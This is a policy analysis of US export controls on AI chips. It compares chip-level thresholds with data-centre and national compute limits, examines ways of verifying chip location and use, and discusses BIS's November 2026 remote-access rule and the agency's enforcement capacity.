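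The buyer's government can also cancel the penalty with subsidies. IFP's forecasts allow for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies for buying H200s. At a 45% penalty, that would cover the extra cost of clusters that would have cost about $33 billion with B300s. The subsidies would not change the invoice price, so a regulator looking only at invoices would not see that the buyer was paying less.

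### Substitutes for the market price

BIS could choose an official reference price and use it for every sale. The exchange operator CME planned to provide something close to one. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that CME would list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices, giving AI computing its first public reference price. Campbell then reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the launch was delayed because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would not approve the contracts in time.

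杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that the futures would follow indexes from Silicon Data, which collects rental prices from cloud companies, data centres and private deals and converts them into a standard hourly price. An index like this would settle which price to use, and BIS could update the figure once or twice a year to give exporters some certainty. However, a chip that has not gone on sale has no rental price. The government had to decide on the B30A when only press reports of its price existed. A general index also wouldn't measure what a subsidised buyer in China pays.

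Using manufacturing cost instead of price would remove the seller's margin from the calculation. It would correctly treat the B300 and B30A as similar, because the B30A has half the performance and half the silicon and memory. But the H20 would look like terrible value for training, since it costs about as much to make as a far faster chip, even though Nvidia sold it cheaply. Manufacturing costs are also confidential, and they depend on yield, the share of chips that work, which is hard for outsiders to know. IFP cites yield estimates of 5 to 20% for Huawei's AI chips and assumes at least 60% for Nvidia's. At 12.5%, Huawei would have to make eight dies for every one that works, so each working die would cost almost five times as much as at a 60% yield, even if a wafer cost the same.

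Energy per operation is much easier to measure. At maximum power, an H200 server uses 1.52 times as much energy per 8-bit operation as a B300 server, close to the overall cost ratio of 1.45. The match is a coincidence, because energy makes up only a tenth of the cost. IFP's assumptions for the B30A give an energy ratio of 0.83 and a cost ratio of 1.24, so the B30A would rank better than the B300 under an energy threshold, even though it is more expensive to use. A manufacturer could also change a chip's rating by running it at a lower speed, which usually reduces energy per operation.

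Performance density is already on the US control list and works as a rough substitute for price-performance, since silicon is a large part of what a chip costs to make. The B30A has the same density as the B300 if it has exactly half the dies and half the speed. BIS can calculate density without knowing the chip's price, and the seller cannot change it with a discount. But density does not account for memory. The H20's density is about a seventh of the H100's, yet at the server prices of early 2025 it gave buyers more than twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H200.

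## What would have to be observed or reported

A market price is hard to use in law because it differs between buyers and changes from week to week. The other system-level metrics are also hard to use because they depend on facts that no data sheet contains, and the people who know those facts are often not the ones who need an export licence.

| Metric | What someone must know | Who knows it | When | How to check it | How often it changes |
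|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a cluster | How many chips of each model work together | The operator | After installation | Inspection, equipment orders, power use | When the operator expands or divides the cluster |
| Aggregate TPP of a data centre | How many chips of each model are on site and, for a limit on rentals, who uses them | The operator and any resellers | Chips on delivery, users once they sign up | Serial numbers, contracts, usage logs | Chips every few months, users daily |
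| Total of a buyer or country | All chips owned or rented, at every site | Large owners know their own totals, but nobody knows a country's | Months later | Comparing sales, customs and ownership records | With every delivery |
| Network between chips | Speed of the links, layout of cables and switches | The operator and the network supplier | After installation | Inspection, test runs | When the operator changes cables or settings |
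| Performance per dollar | The chip's speed and its price or rent | Buyer and seller | At the sale | Invoices, price indexes | Weekly for rents |

Timing is a problem for the first and fourth rows. BIS decides on a licence before the chips ship, but the cluster and its network don't exist until the customer installs them. Until then BIS can only review a plan, which the customer may later change for good reasons.

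A data centre operator has to keep a list of chips, which grows every few months when new ones arrive, and a list of tenants, who can start work within minutes of signing up. A country's total is harder to compile because the records are held in different places. Nvidia knows its own sales, a cloud company knows its own fleet, and a customs office knows what importers declared. An agency would have to combine these records, remove the chips that appear twice and accept a figure that is some months old.

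### Sales records and serial numbers

Very few companies make AI chips or their main parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used in AI accelerators, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. A government with access to these companies' records could get a good count of new AI chips without visiting data centres.

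Tracking chips after the first sale would require a registry that records each chip's identifier and every change of owner or location until the chip is destroyed. Ansari rates a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Analysis of customs data can already reveal unusual trade routes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to stay workable even if governments lower their thresholds substantially, because a registry tracks each chip individually, regardless of the size of the building it ends up in.

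A registry of new chips would miss the ones already in use. If the world's stock doubled every year and nobody scrapped anything, the registry would cover half the stock after one year and three-quarters after two. Owners would have to declare the rest, or someone would have to find it.

According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It identified the facilities for only 15%, or about three million chips. The second figure could be higher, since Epoch AI looked only for sites large enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Even so, public sources currently show much more about who owns chips than about where they are, so they help much more with a cap on a company's total than with a threshold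 on a cluster or a data centre.

### How many chips China has

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the chips to China. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to owners Epoch AI could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten quote these numbers without error ranges, but the second group is large enough to make the Chinese total uncertain. If a third of those chips were in China, the Chinese total would double.

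Other estimates suggest that 1.12 million is too low. The restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis believes are in China would alone come to about a million H100s, or perhaps 750,000 chips if they were all B300s. China also has the H20s that Nvidia sold there legally and several years of Huawei's production. The two estimates have different dates and methods, so some of the gap may not be real. Estimates of Huawei's output also vary, with the US Commerce Department's projection for 2025 at half the highest public estimate.

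Differences of this size matter for a cap on national totals. If China has 1.12 million chips, the rest of the world has 19.1 million. Even if all of those were in the United States, China's stock would be 5.9% of the American one, which by a simple count is above the 5% limit in the SCALE Act. China would exceed the 10% in Moolenaar's earlier letter only if the United States had fewer than 11.2 million chips.

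But adding up TPP instead of counting chips would reduce China's share, and so would leaving out H20s, as the bill does by default. Counting smuggled chips would raise it. An official inventory could therefore put China's share above or below 5%, depending on how officials treated H20s and chips they could not observe.

### Exporters' reports

An exporter knows the model, quantity, price and first destination of a shipment, and these details are the most dependable information an agency receives. Applicants for licences to export H200-class chips must also identify downstream users and disclose prospective remote users, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank.

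Exporters get their information about who will use the chips from the buyer, and they have few ways to test it. Tang and Tran consider end use inside China very difficult to verify, because chips can move after import and the company on the paperwork may not be the one that benefits. An agency can add up quantities from exporters' reports with some confidence, but it should treat what exporters say about users as claims to check.

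### Location checks on chips

A chip can help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Repeating the test from servers in different places narrows down the area.

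Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that it would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still need research. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate the country in which a chip is running. Tang and Tran report that, as of February 2026, it appeared to work only on the newer Blackwell chips, not the H100 or H200.

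Early prototypes of location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish southern Malaysia from China, over a thousand miles away, but not from Singapore, just across a bridge. The experts whom Tang and Tran consulted saw the checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country. The checks would flag some legitimate chips near borders and miss some diverted ones.

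The Chip Security Act would make some form of check compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted it.

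Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that under the draft, the mechanism could be a location signal, facility inspections or company attestations. One kind is enough, and according to Rehman, the Commerce Department chooses which. The act could therefore lead to continuous signals from every exported chip or to little more than a signed statement.

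In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that negotiators were considering for the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected in December. The industry was divided about whether the requirements were practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America noted that Foster has an interest in the bill and admitted that Nvidia put nothing in writing. But Nvidia's own location software supports his account, at least for country-level checks.

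Location checks would help with only some of the metrics. They would make a country's total more reliable, but at their current accuracy they would not show which building a chip is in. Even perfect checks could not show whose work a chip is doing or which other chips it is working with.

### Cloud providers' customer and usage records

Cloud providers know more than chip sellers about how customers use chips, because they charge by the hour. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to BIS, argued that this makes renting chips out easier to govern than exporting them. A provider can see how much computing each customer uses, check the customer's identity repeatedly and cut off access at any time, none of which a seller can normally do after a sale.

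Bills show chip-hours, which an agency would have to convert into FLOP. At 40% of its 8-bit peak, an H100 needs about 35 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Heim and Egan proposed to start detailed customer checks. At 20% it needs 70 million, so a threshold in chip-hours would treat two customers the same even if one used its chips twice as efficiently and did twice as many operations.

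Ansari rates the use of billing and configuration records as possible now, but these records cover only one provider at a time and exclude companies that own their chips. Ansari gives identity checks the lower rating of near-term, mostly because providers would have to coordinate them.

Heim and Egan suggested two ways to detect compute use that is spread across several providers. American cloud companies could report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted, so that the Commerce Department would notice a sudden rise. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A provider would then learn when a customer close to the threshold was renting large amounts elsewhere.

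Such checks become more intrusive as the threshold falls. Tang and Tran report that several experts thought governments might need a threshold ten times lower than the job they are worried about if a customer could split that job among about ten clusters. Providers would then have to compare payment details, access times and patterns of use across accounts, most of which would belong to researchers and ordinary companies. Heim and Egan had written that controls on cloud providers need not sacrifice privacy, since providers already collect usage data for billing. Their argument is fair for one customer's total at one provider, but it does not cover linking accounts. Other experts in Tang and Tran's group thought a well-chosen threshold could still spare routine users, because frontier training takes so much more compute.

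Finding out what customers are running is harder than measuring how much compute they use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six alerts would be false. The tests also took place in cooperative conditions. To apply the November 2026 rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, a provider would also have to distinguish one kind of AI from another, which is a different task from recognising AI training.

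### Operators' declarations

A data centre operator can usually say how many chips it has, how they are connected and who rents them. Governments can obtain this information by offering operators something in return or by requiring all of them to report it.

BIS took the first approach in October 2024, when it began letting foreign data-centre operators apply for advance approval so that their suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask applicants for detailed information about their customers, security measures and compliance procedures, and that the host country would also have to give assurances. Operators have good reason to answer fully, because they lose the approval if they don't, but BIS learns nothing through the programme about operators that never apply.

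The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures such as energy and water use every year, though for environmental reasons. It makes an exception for defence and civil protection. The Commission has also proposed disclosure rules on energy and water efficiency, which then entered a two-month scrutiny period, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*.

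The 500-kilowatt limit is low enough that any European site with enough H200s to exceed the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would have to report. It corresponds to 49 eight-chip H200 servers, which have an aggregate TPP of about 6.2 million. But newer chips do more computing per kilowatt. A site with 33 B300 servers and no other equipment would use slightly less than 500 kilowatts and would not have to report, even though its aggregate TPP would be about 14 million.

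The reports do not list AI chips. A bank's data centre full of ordinary processors can use as much electricity as one that trains language models, so the energy figures give only an upper limit on AI compute at each site. Adding two lines to the form, for the number and model of AI chips, would make the register a rough record of AI compute for most of the European industry.

### On-site inspection

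Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and trace cables, so they can check a declared cluster better than anyone outside the building. Ansari rates inspection as possible now, but says it takes a lot of labour and shows conditions only on the day of the visit. The most demanding form, which combines short-notice visits, tests on sampled hardware and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

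Sampling greatly reduces the work. If 1% of the chips on a site's register were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the register listed 10,000 chips or 100,000. A team could check that many serial numbers in a short visit. Visiting enough sites is harder. When Congress required visits to exported supercomputers in the 1990s, officials completed checks on only 27% of the machines shipped in fiscal year 1998.

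The committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal training and calls the piece a quick reading of the bill, objects that visits need to be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections. I think the objection is sound because a visit on a known date gives much weaker evidence about the rest of the year. However, the word "periodic" would still allow the Commerce Department to arrange unannounced visits.

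### Electricity use and satellite images

The sources described so far depend on someone's cooperation. Satellite imagery does not, but it reveals only large sites. The next table uses figures from Koopmanschap and Barten to show how the visible signs of a data centre change with its size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres this size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
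| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these facilities stands out because its 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres but need the kind of cooling towers that usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits entirely into a 12-metre container.

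The 10-megawatt limit comes from one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, though four is a very small number. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. They also warn that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

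Most of the thresholds governments have considered are below this limit. At one kilowatt per chip, 758 H100s (the threshold of November 2026) use about 0.8 megawatts, and 1,493 H100s (the 2022 definition of a supercomputer) use 1.5 megawatts. Executive Order 14110's threshold of about 50,500 H100s, which use more than 50 megawatts, was the only American cluster threshold that a satellite could help enforce.

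Electricity records can reveal somewhat smaller sites, but using them requires the power company's cooperation. Data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate all day, unlike office buildings, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Small jobs don't stand out from ordinary customers' power use. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, which is an average of 150 kilowatts. Millions of mid-size commercial customers have loads of roughly that size.

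Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for finding large sites but only near-term for identifying AI, and notes that no published study has measured how often the method would misclassify other work as AI training. Without that figure, a regulator could use electricity data to choose sites for inspection, but not to prove a violation.

### Meters built into chips

A meter on each chip would record how many operations the chip had done, regardless of who owned it or where it was. This would be the most direct evidence of compliance with a limit on training FLOP, and regulators wouldn't have to guess how efficiently a customer used its chip-hours. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security blocks over each chip, which would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

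The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Its designers intended these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them too weak to rely on if an owner has a reason to mislead. Ansari thinks secure meters need research because nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

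A related method, workload attestation, uses a protected area of the chip to produce a signed record of the program the chip has run. The H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that current versions do not support jobs that run on several chips at once. Until they do, attestation can confirm a small test but not a training run on thousands of chips.

### One data centre with five tenants

The November 2026 rule needs accurate commercial records but none of these advanced methods. Suppose a data centre in Spain has 1,600 H200s and two racks of 72 GB300s. An authority wants to know whether the data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries.

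| Tenant | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese retailer | 320 H200s | 5.07 million | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker | 72 GB300s | 4.32 million | Yes |
| European reseller | 400 H200s | 6.33 million | Only what listed companies use |
| Start-up with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent | 200 H200s | 3.17 million | No |
| Spanish universities | 680 H200s, 72 GB300s | 15.09 million | No |

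The authority would start with the operator's inventory of serial numbers and models, which it could check against delivery records and a sample of the machines. The site has an aggregate TPP of 34 million. If that total were below 12 million and the site had no links to others, the inquiry could end there, because no tenant's share could exceed the threshold.

Next it would need contracts and logs that show which chips each tenant could use at which times. It would then use company registers and ownership declarations to establish each tenant's ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership, so the operator should already have a file on each customer. The two Chinese subsidiaries together come to 9.39 million.

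The total now depends on who uses the reseller's H200s. If the reseller's only customer from a listed country uses 160 of them, the total rises to 11.92 million, which leaves room for five more H200s. If that customer uses all 400, the total is 15.72 million. The operator may not know how many the customer uses, so the authority would have to get the reseller's customer list and logs.

The authority needs hourly records or, as a more cautious measure, the maximum number of chips that each contract allows, because monthly bills do not show how many chips a customer uses at once. A customer with 160 chips for a 720-hour month pays for 115,200 chip-hours, and so does a customer with 320 chips for half the month, but in the second case the site reaches 14.45 million for two weeks.

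Three further facts could change the result. If the retailer uses its chips only to recommend products, the exemption could remove 5.07 million from the total, but the authority would need evidence of what the chips are running. If a Chinese company bought the start-up, the total would rise to 15.09 million with no change to the hardware or the rental contracts. If the operator's network connects the site to another data centre, the authority would have to collect the same records there and add the two totals.

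These sums also assume that the rule adds up the compute of all the listed companies. If it applies to each company separately, the largest single figure is 5.07 million, or 6.33 million if one listed company rents everything the reseller has. In either case, the operator needs no licence.

Observing the site from outside would add almost nothing. It uses about 2.3 megawatts whoever its tenants are, and a location check would only confirm that every chip is in Spain.

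## Why most controls still begin with the chip

Governments still start with the chip in large part because chips are easier to check than data centres. An exporter can check a chip against entry 3A090 using only its data sheet, while an authority needs several sets of commercial records to check one data centre against the November 2026 threshold. Governments also have other reasons, though some are weaker than they look.

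### The reasons BIS has given

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never relied on chip thresholds alone. When it introduced the AI chip thresholds in October 2022, it put both the chips and the computers containing them on the control list (BIS, 2022). It called chips "an essential component" of supercomputers and other advanced computing equipment, which it linked to weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), from later that month, list the supercomputer control alongside the chip control.

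BIS revised the thresholds a year later. Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) quotes BIS's aims of keeping the controls effective and durable and closing loopholes. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS generally maintained the 2022 performance threshold and refined it. Nvidia had designed chips to fit the first thresholds, and BIS responded mainly by improving the chip thresholds.

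In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a more practical reason for another revision. Members of the public had asked for more procedures for checking customers, and BIS wanted to help chip factories and packaging companies comply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the new control in its November 2026 remote-access rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, and BIS wanted to stop such companies from using the same chips remotely in large numbers. BIS thus justified its threshold on aggregate TPP as a way to make the chip controls work.

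None of these statements compares a threshold on chips with one on clusters or national totals. The closest to an official argument for simple ratings is BIS's 2006 guide to Adjusted Peak Performance, which called for a number that exporters could easily calculate and the government could audit, but that guide was about whole computers rather than chips. The case for preferring chips comes mostly from analysts and from the way export law works.

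### Export law classifies things that ship

The US control list gives each kind of product an entry. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The matching entry for computers is 4A090. An exporter first finds the entry for its product, then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination and whether an exception applies, and finally checks the buyer and the intended use. The first two steps require little more than the product's data sheet and the destination address, but the last requires information about the customer.

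Export control procedures suit a chip or a server but not a cluster, which never crosses a border as one object. A cluster's parts may arrive from several suppliers over many months, and no supplier has to know about the others. Tang and Tran describe export controls as "built around discrete, shippable items" and argue that remote computing strains that framework.

Liability is easier to prove for listed items, which gives BIS another reason to prefer them. In a civil case about a listed chip, BIS does not have to prove that the exporter knew it needed a licence. It can rely on the chip's specifications and the shipping record. Under the remote-access rule, BIS has to prove that the exporter had "knowledge" of the planned use, which may require emails, contracts or evidence that the exporter ignored obvious warnings.

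Item-based law makes the chip a convenient place to start, but this procedure does not require the listed item to be a chip. The US government rated whole computers from 1991 onwards, and a 72-chip rack can be shipped as a unit, just like a single server. BIS could set a threshold for the combined TPP of a rack, but entry 4A090 instead controls computers based on the chips inside them. BIS can also use end-use controls to regulate systems that are not shipped in one piece, as it did with Chinese supercomputers in 2022.

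Classifying a chip is also harder for some companies than checking a data sheet. A chip factory receives a circuit layout from a designer and may never see a finished specification. According to Morrison Foerster, the January 2025 rule deals with this by requiring factories and packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under paragraph .a of 3A090 and are for data centres, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the factory or packager can overcome the presumption in another way. In November 2026, BIS narrowed those other options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

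### A fixed rating and a changing cluster

A chip's performance rating does not change when it is resold. An H100 found in Shenzhen three years after Nvidia sold it still has a TPP of 15,832, and its presence there is evidence that someone may have broken the law. A cluster of 1,000 H100s in Malaysia is much weaker evidence, because the operator may rent it to Malaysian banks one month and to a Chinese developer the next. The operator can also divide the cluster by changing its network settings, or enlarge it by connecting more servers.

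The best objection is that companies can design chips to stay within a fixed threshold. Nvidia built the A800 and H800 to meet the 2022 limits and the H20 to meet the 2023 limits. BIS took about 12 months to cover the first two chips and about 18 months to require a licence for the H20. During both periods, Chinese buyers could order as many of the permitted chips as Nvidia could supply.

Operators can also stay just below a system threshold, but each gains less from it. A data centre can supply Chinese companies with at most 757 H100s without a licence under the November rule, whereas a chip designer that stays just below a chip threshold can sell a million units. However, a customer can get around the system threshold by renting 757 more H100s from another operator.

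A chip threshold gives regulators more time to respond to workarounds. A new chip takes many months to design and manufacture, so BIS has some time to notice it, while a customer can split its work between two cloud companies in days. But BIS has made limited use of this advantage, taking a year or more to respond to each new chip except the B30A, which the Trump administration blocked before Nvidia could export any.

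### Few makers and many operators

A regulator would rather control a product through a handful of manufacturers than through thousands of users. Very few companies make AI chips or their main parts, while at least 1,325 data centres hold the equivalent of 1,000 H100s or more. BIS can tell Nvidia in one letter that a chip needs a licence, as it did for the H20.

The strength of this argument for chip controls depends on the system threshold. BIS expected its 2024 reporting proposal to affect no more than 15 companies, so there are also few operators at that scale. A threshold of 758 H100s would cover many operators, and the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s could cover tens of thousands.

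Concentration also helps less after the first sale. Chips pass from the manufacturer to a server maker, then often to a distributor and finally to an operator, and someone can divert them at any of the later steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Such a scheme bypasses a chip threshold because the sellers misstate where the hardware is going.

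A data centre is harder to move than a chip. A government that knows of one can return next year and find it in the same place, while a pallet of servers could be in another country within a week. It is therefore easier to control chips at the factory and data centres later.

### How much certainty a seller gets

A published TPP threshold lets a seller determine whether a chip needs a licence before signing a contract. It also lets investors and chip designers plan products years ahead. A threshold that depends on the customer's other hardware or tenants doesn't provide this certainty, and whether the chip needs a licence can change after delivery.

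In practice, sellers of AI chips have had much less certainty than this suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for the H20 although the chip was below every published threshold, and it left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations for almost two years without enforcing it. Under the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, a seller can tell from the specifications that an H200 needs a licence for China, but not whether BIS will grant one.

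Advice from the agency could make up for some of this, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Less engagement is a problem under any metric, but it is worse for a rule with terms as open to interpretation as "linked data centers".

A system-level rule can offer certainty if it includes a simple safe range. A data centre with 500 H100s and no link to any other site cannot exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, whoever its tenants are, so its suppliers can be sure that this control doesn't apply. Suppliers to larger sites, which the rule is meant for, don't have that certainty because whether the control applies depends on the sites' tenants.

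### A small agency

BIS is small for an agency that controls exports ranging from machine tools to missile parts. GAO found that its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. Much of the recent funding went to controls on Russia and a new office for supply-chain security. BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

The next table combines the total budgets reported by Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, with the enforcement figures from Kessler's testimony.

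| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The overseas staff has already grown. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, when BIS wanted 30. But 25 is still very few. To visit 1,325 data centres in a year, each officer would have to inspect 53, and they also have to check buyers of every other controlled product. Some of those data centres are in the United States, where domestic agents could go instead.

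Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The figures support the complaint, although an official asking for money has a reason to stress the shortage. SemiAnalysis estimated the suspect trade in AI servers at $11 billion or more in 2026, about 90 times what BIS spent on enforcement. The whole enforcement budget would buy about 230 B300 servers at $530,000 each.

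The shortage may have been a reason for choosing chip thresholds, but Kessler did not say so, and the inference is only partly convincing. Chip thresholds save BIS work at the start because exporters classify their own products. But BIS also expected the thresholds to produce far more licence applications than the supercomputer control.

BIS also has a heavy workload after shipment. Under a chip threshold, it has to monitor hundreds of thousands of separate chips that people can resell or smuggle. With a system threshold, it has fewer places to watch but must learn much more about each one. Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now better placed than other parts of government to support enforcement, since the controls increasingly depend on detailed and timely information.

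BIS's planned hiring follows the existing model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, BIS asked for 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to help with licence decisions and serve as technical witnesses. Agents and engineers could investigate a data centre, but auditing months of rental contracts and usage logs is closer to accounting, and BIS would also need people who can do that.

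Congress can also change the size of BIS. It gave the agency $235 million for fiscal year 2026, after the administration had asked for $303 million. A shortage of inspectors is therefore a good reason not to adopt a demanding rule this year, but not to rule one out permanently.

### Resistance to quantity limits

A chip threshold applies to a product, while a quota limits how much compute a customer or country may have. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The timing suggests that the protests mattered, but they covered the entire rule, including its ranking of countries, so they do not show how much opposition the quantity limits alone would have caused.

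Later events point the other way. The January 2026 licences for China carry a volume cap, BIS again drafted global quantity tiers before withdrawing them, and the SCALE Act would cap China's total compute. Washington has been much more reluctant to limit friendly countries than to limit China.

A quantity limit can also be generous. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Companies have little reason to oppose a cap that high, because BIS would presumptively have refused those sales without the new licensing policy.

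Chip companies also resist chip thresholds that cost them sales. The main difference is that country quotas draw objections from more parties. A ban on selling a chip to China affects its maker and its Chinese customers, while a quota for Malaysia or India also affects an allied or neutral government, the cloud companies building there and the banks that lend to them.

### Combining the two kinds of threshold

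Chip and system thresholds can work together in a single rule. Under the remote-access rule, an exporter needs a licence only if its product meets a chip test and the data centre also meets an aggregate test. The second test adds up the TPP of chips that have already passed the first:

counted TPP = sum of (number of chips × TPP per chip), for chips covered by 3A090

Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 400 H100s and 3,000 H20s to one Chinese company.

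| | 400 H100s | 3,000 H20s | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 6.33 million | 7.10 million | 13.44 million |
| TPP counted under the rule | 6.33 million | 0 | 6.33 million |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,340 | 12,000 | 13,340 |

The full total exceeds 12,000,000, but the counted total is about half that, so this control does not require a licence. The uncounted chips supply 90% of the memory bandwidth, which matters most for running language models. The system test therefore misses any chips that the chip test misses, however carefully BIS chooses the aggregate figure.

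Changing the chip threshold would also change which systems the system threshold covers. If BIS raised every TPP threshold in 3A090 to 21,000 and dropped the density limits, 3A090 would no longer cover the H200. A data centre could then rent 100,000 H200s to Chinese companies, and the November rule would not apply even though the chips' aggregate TPP would be 132 times the system threshold.

The AI Diffusion Rule had the same structure, so slower chips did not use up any country's allocation.

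Filtering by chip spares operators from having to count every gaming card and office computer. But a regulator can set the filter lower than the ordinary licensing threshold. The 2022 supercomputer control does this by covering chips in entry 3A991, which are too slow for 3A090. BIS could similarly count H20s towards the remote-access threshold while still letting companies ship small numbers of them freely. Operators would have more chips to track, though most already keep such records for billing.

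Proposals to regulate cloud services also start from the chip. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted discussed a "tiered cloud" in which customers would face stricter checks for Blackwell-class systems and have broader access to older hardware. They considered this "quite doable" for overseas data centres, because BIS can attach conditions to the export of the chips. For data centres in the United States, there may be no export to which BIS can attach conditions, and the legal position is harder.

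### What the November 2026 rule has shown so far

The rule shows that a system-level threshold can become law without a new category for clusters on the control list. BIS attached the threshold to the intended use of products already on the list, so it could keep its existing licences, definitions and penalties. It also did not wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control authority directly to cloud services. The House had passed that bill by February 2026.

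It is not yet clear how well BIS can enforce the rule. By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and the 90-day deadline for existing arrangements had not yet passed. Kessler reported that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which shows that BIS can punish large companies. But the cases named in that testimony concerned chip-making equipment, design software, electronics and diverted servers, so they are not evidence that BIS can add up the tenants of a foreign data centre.

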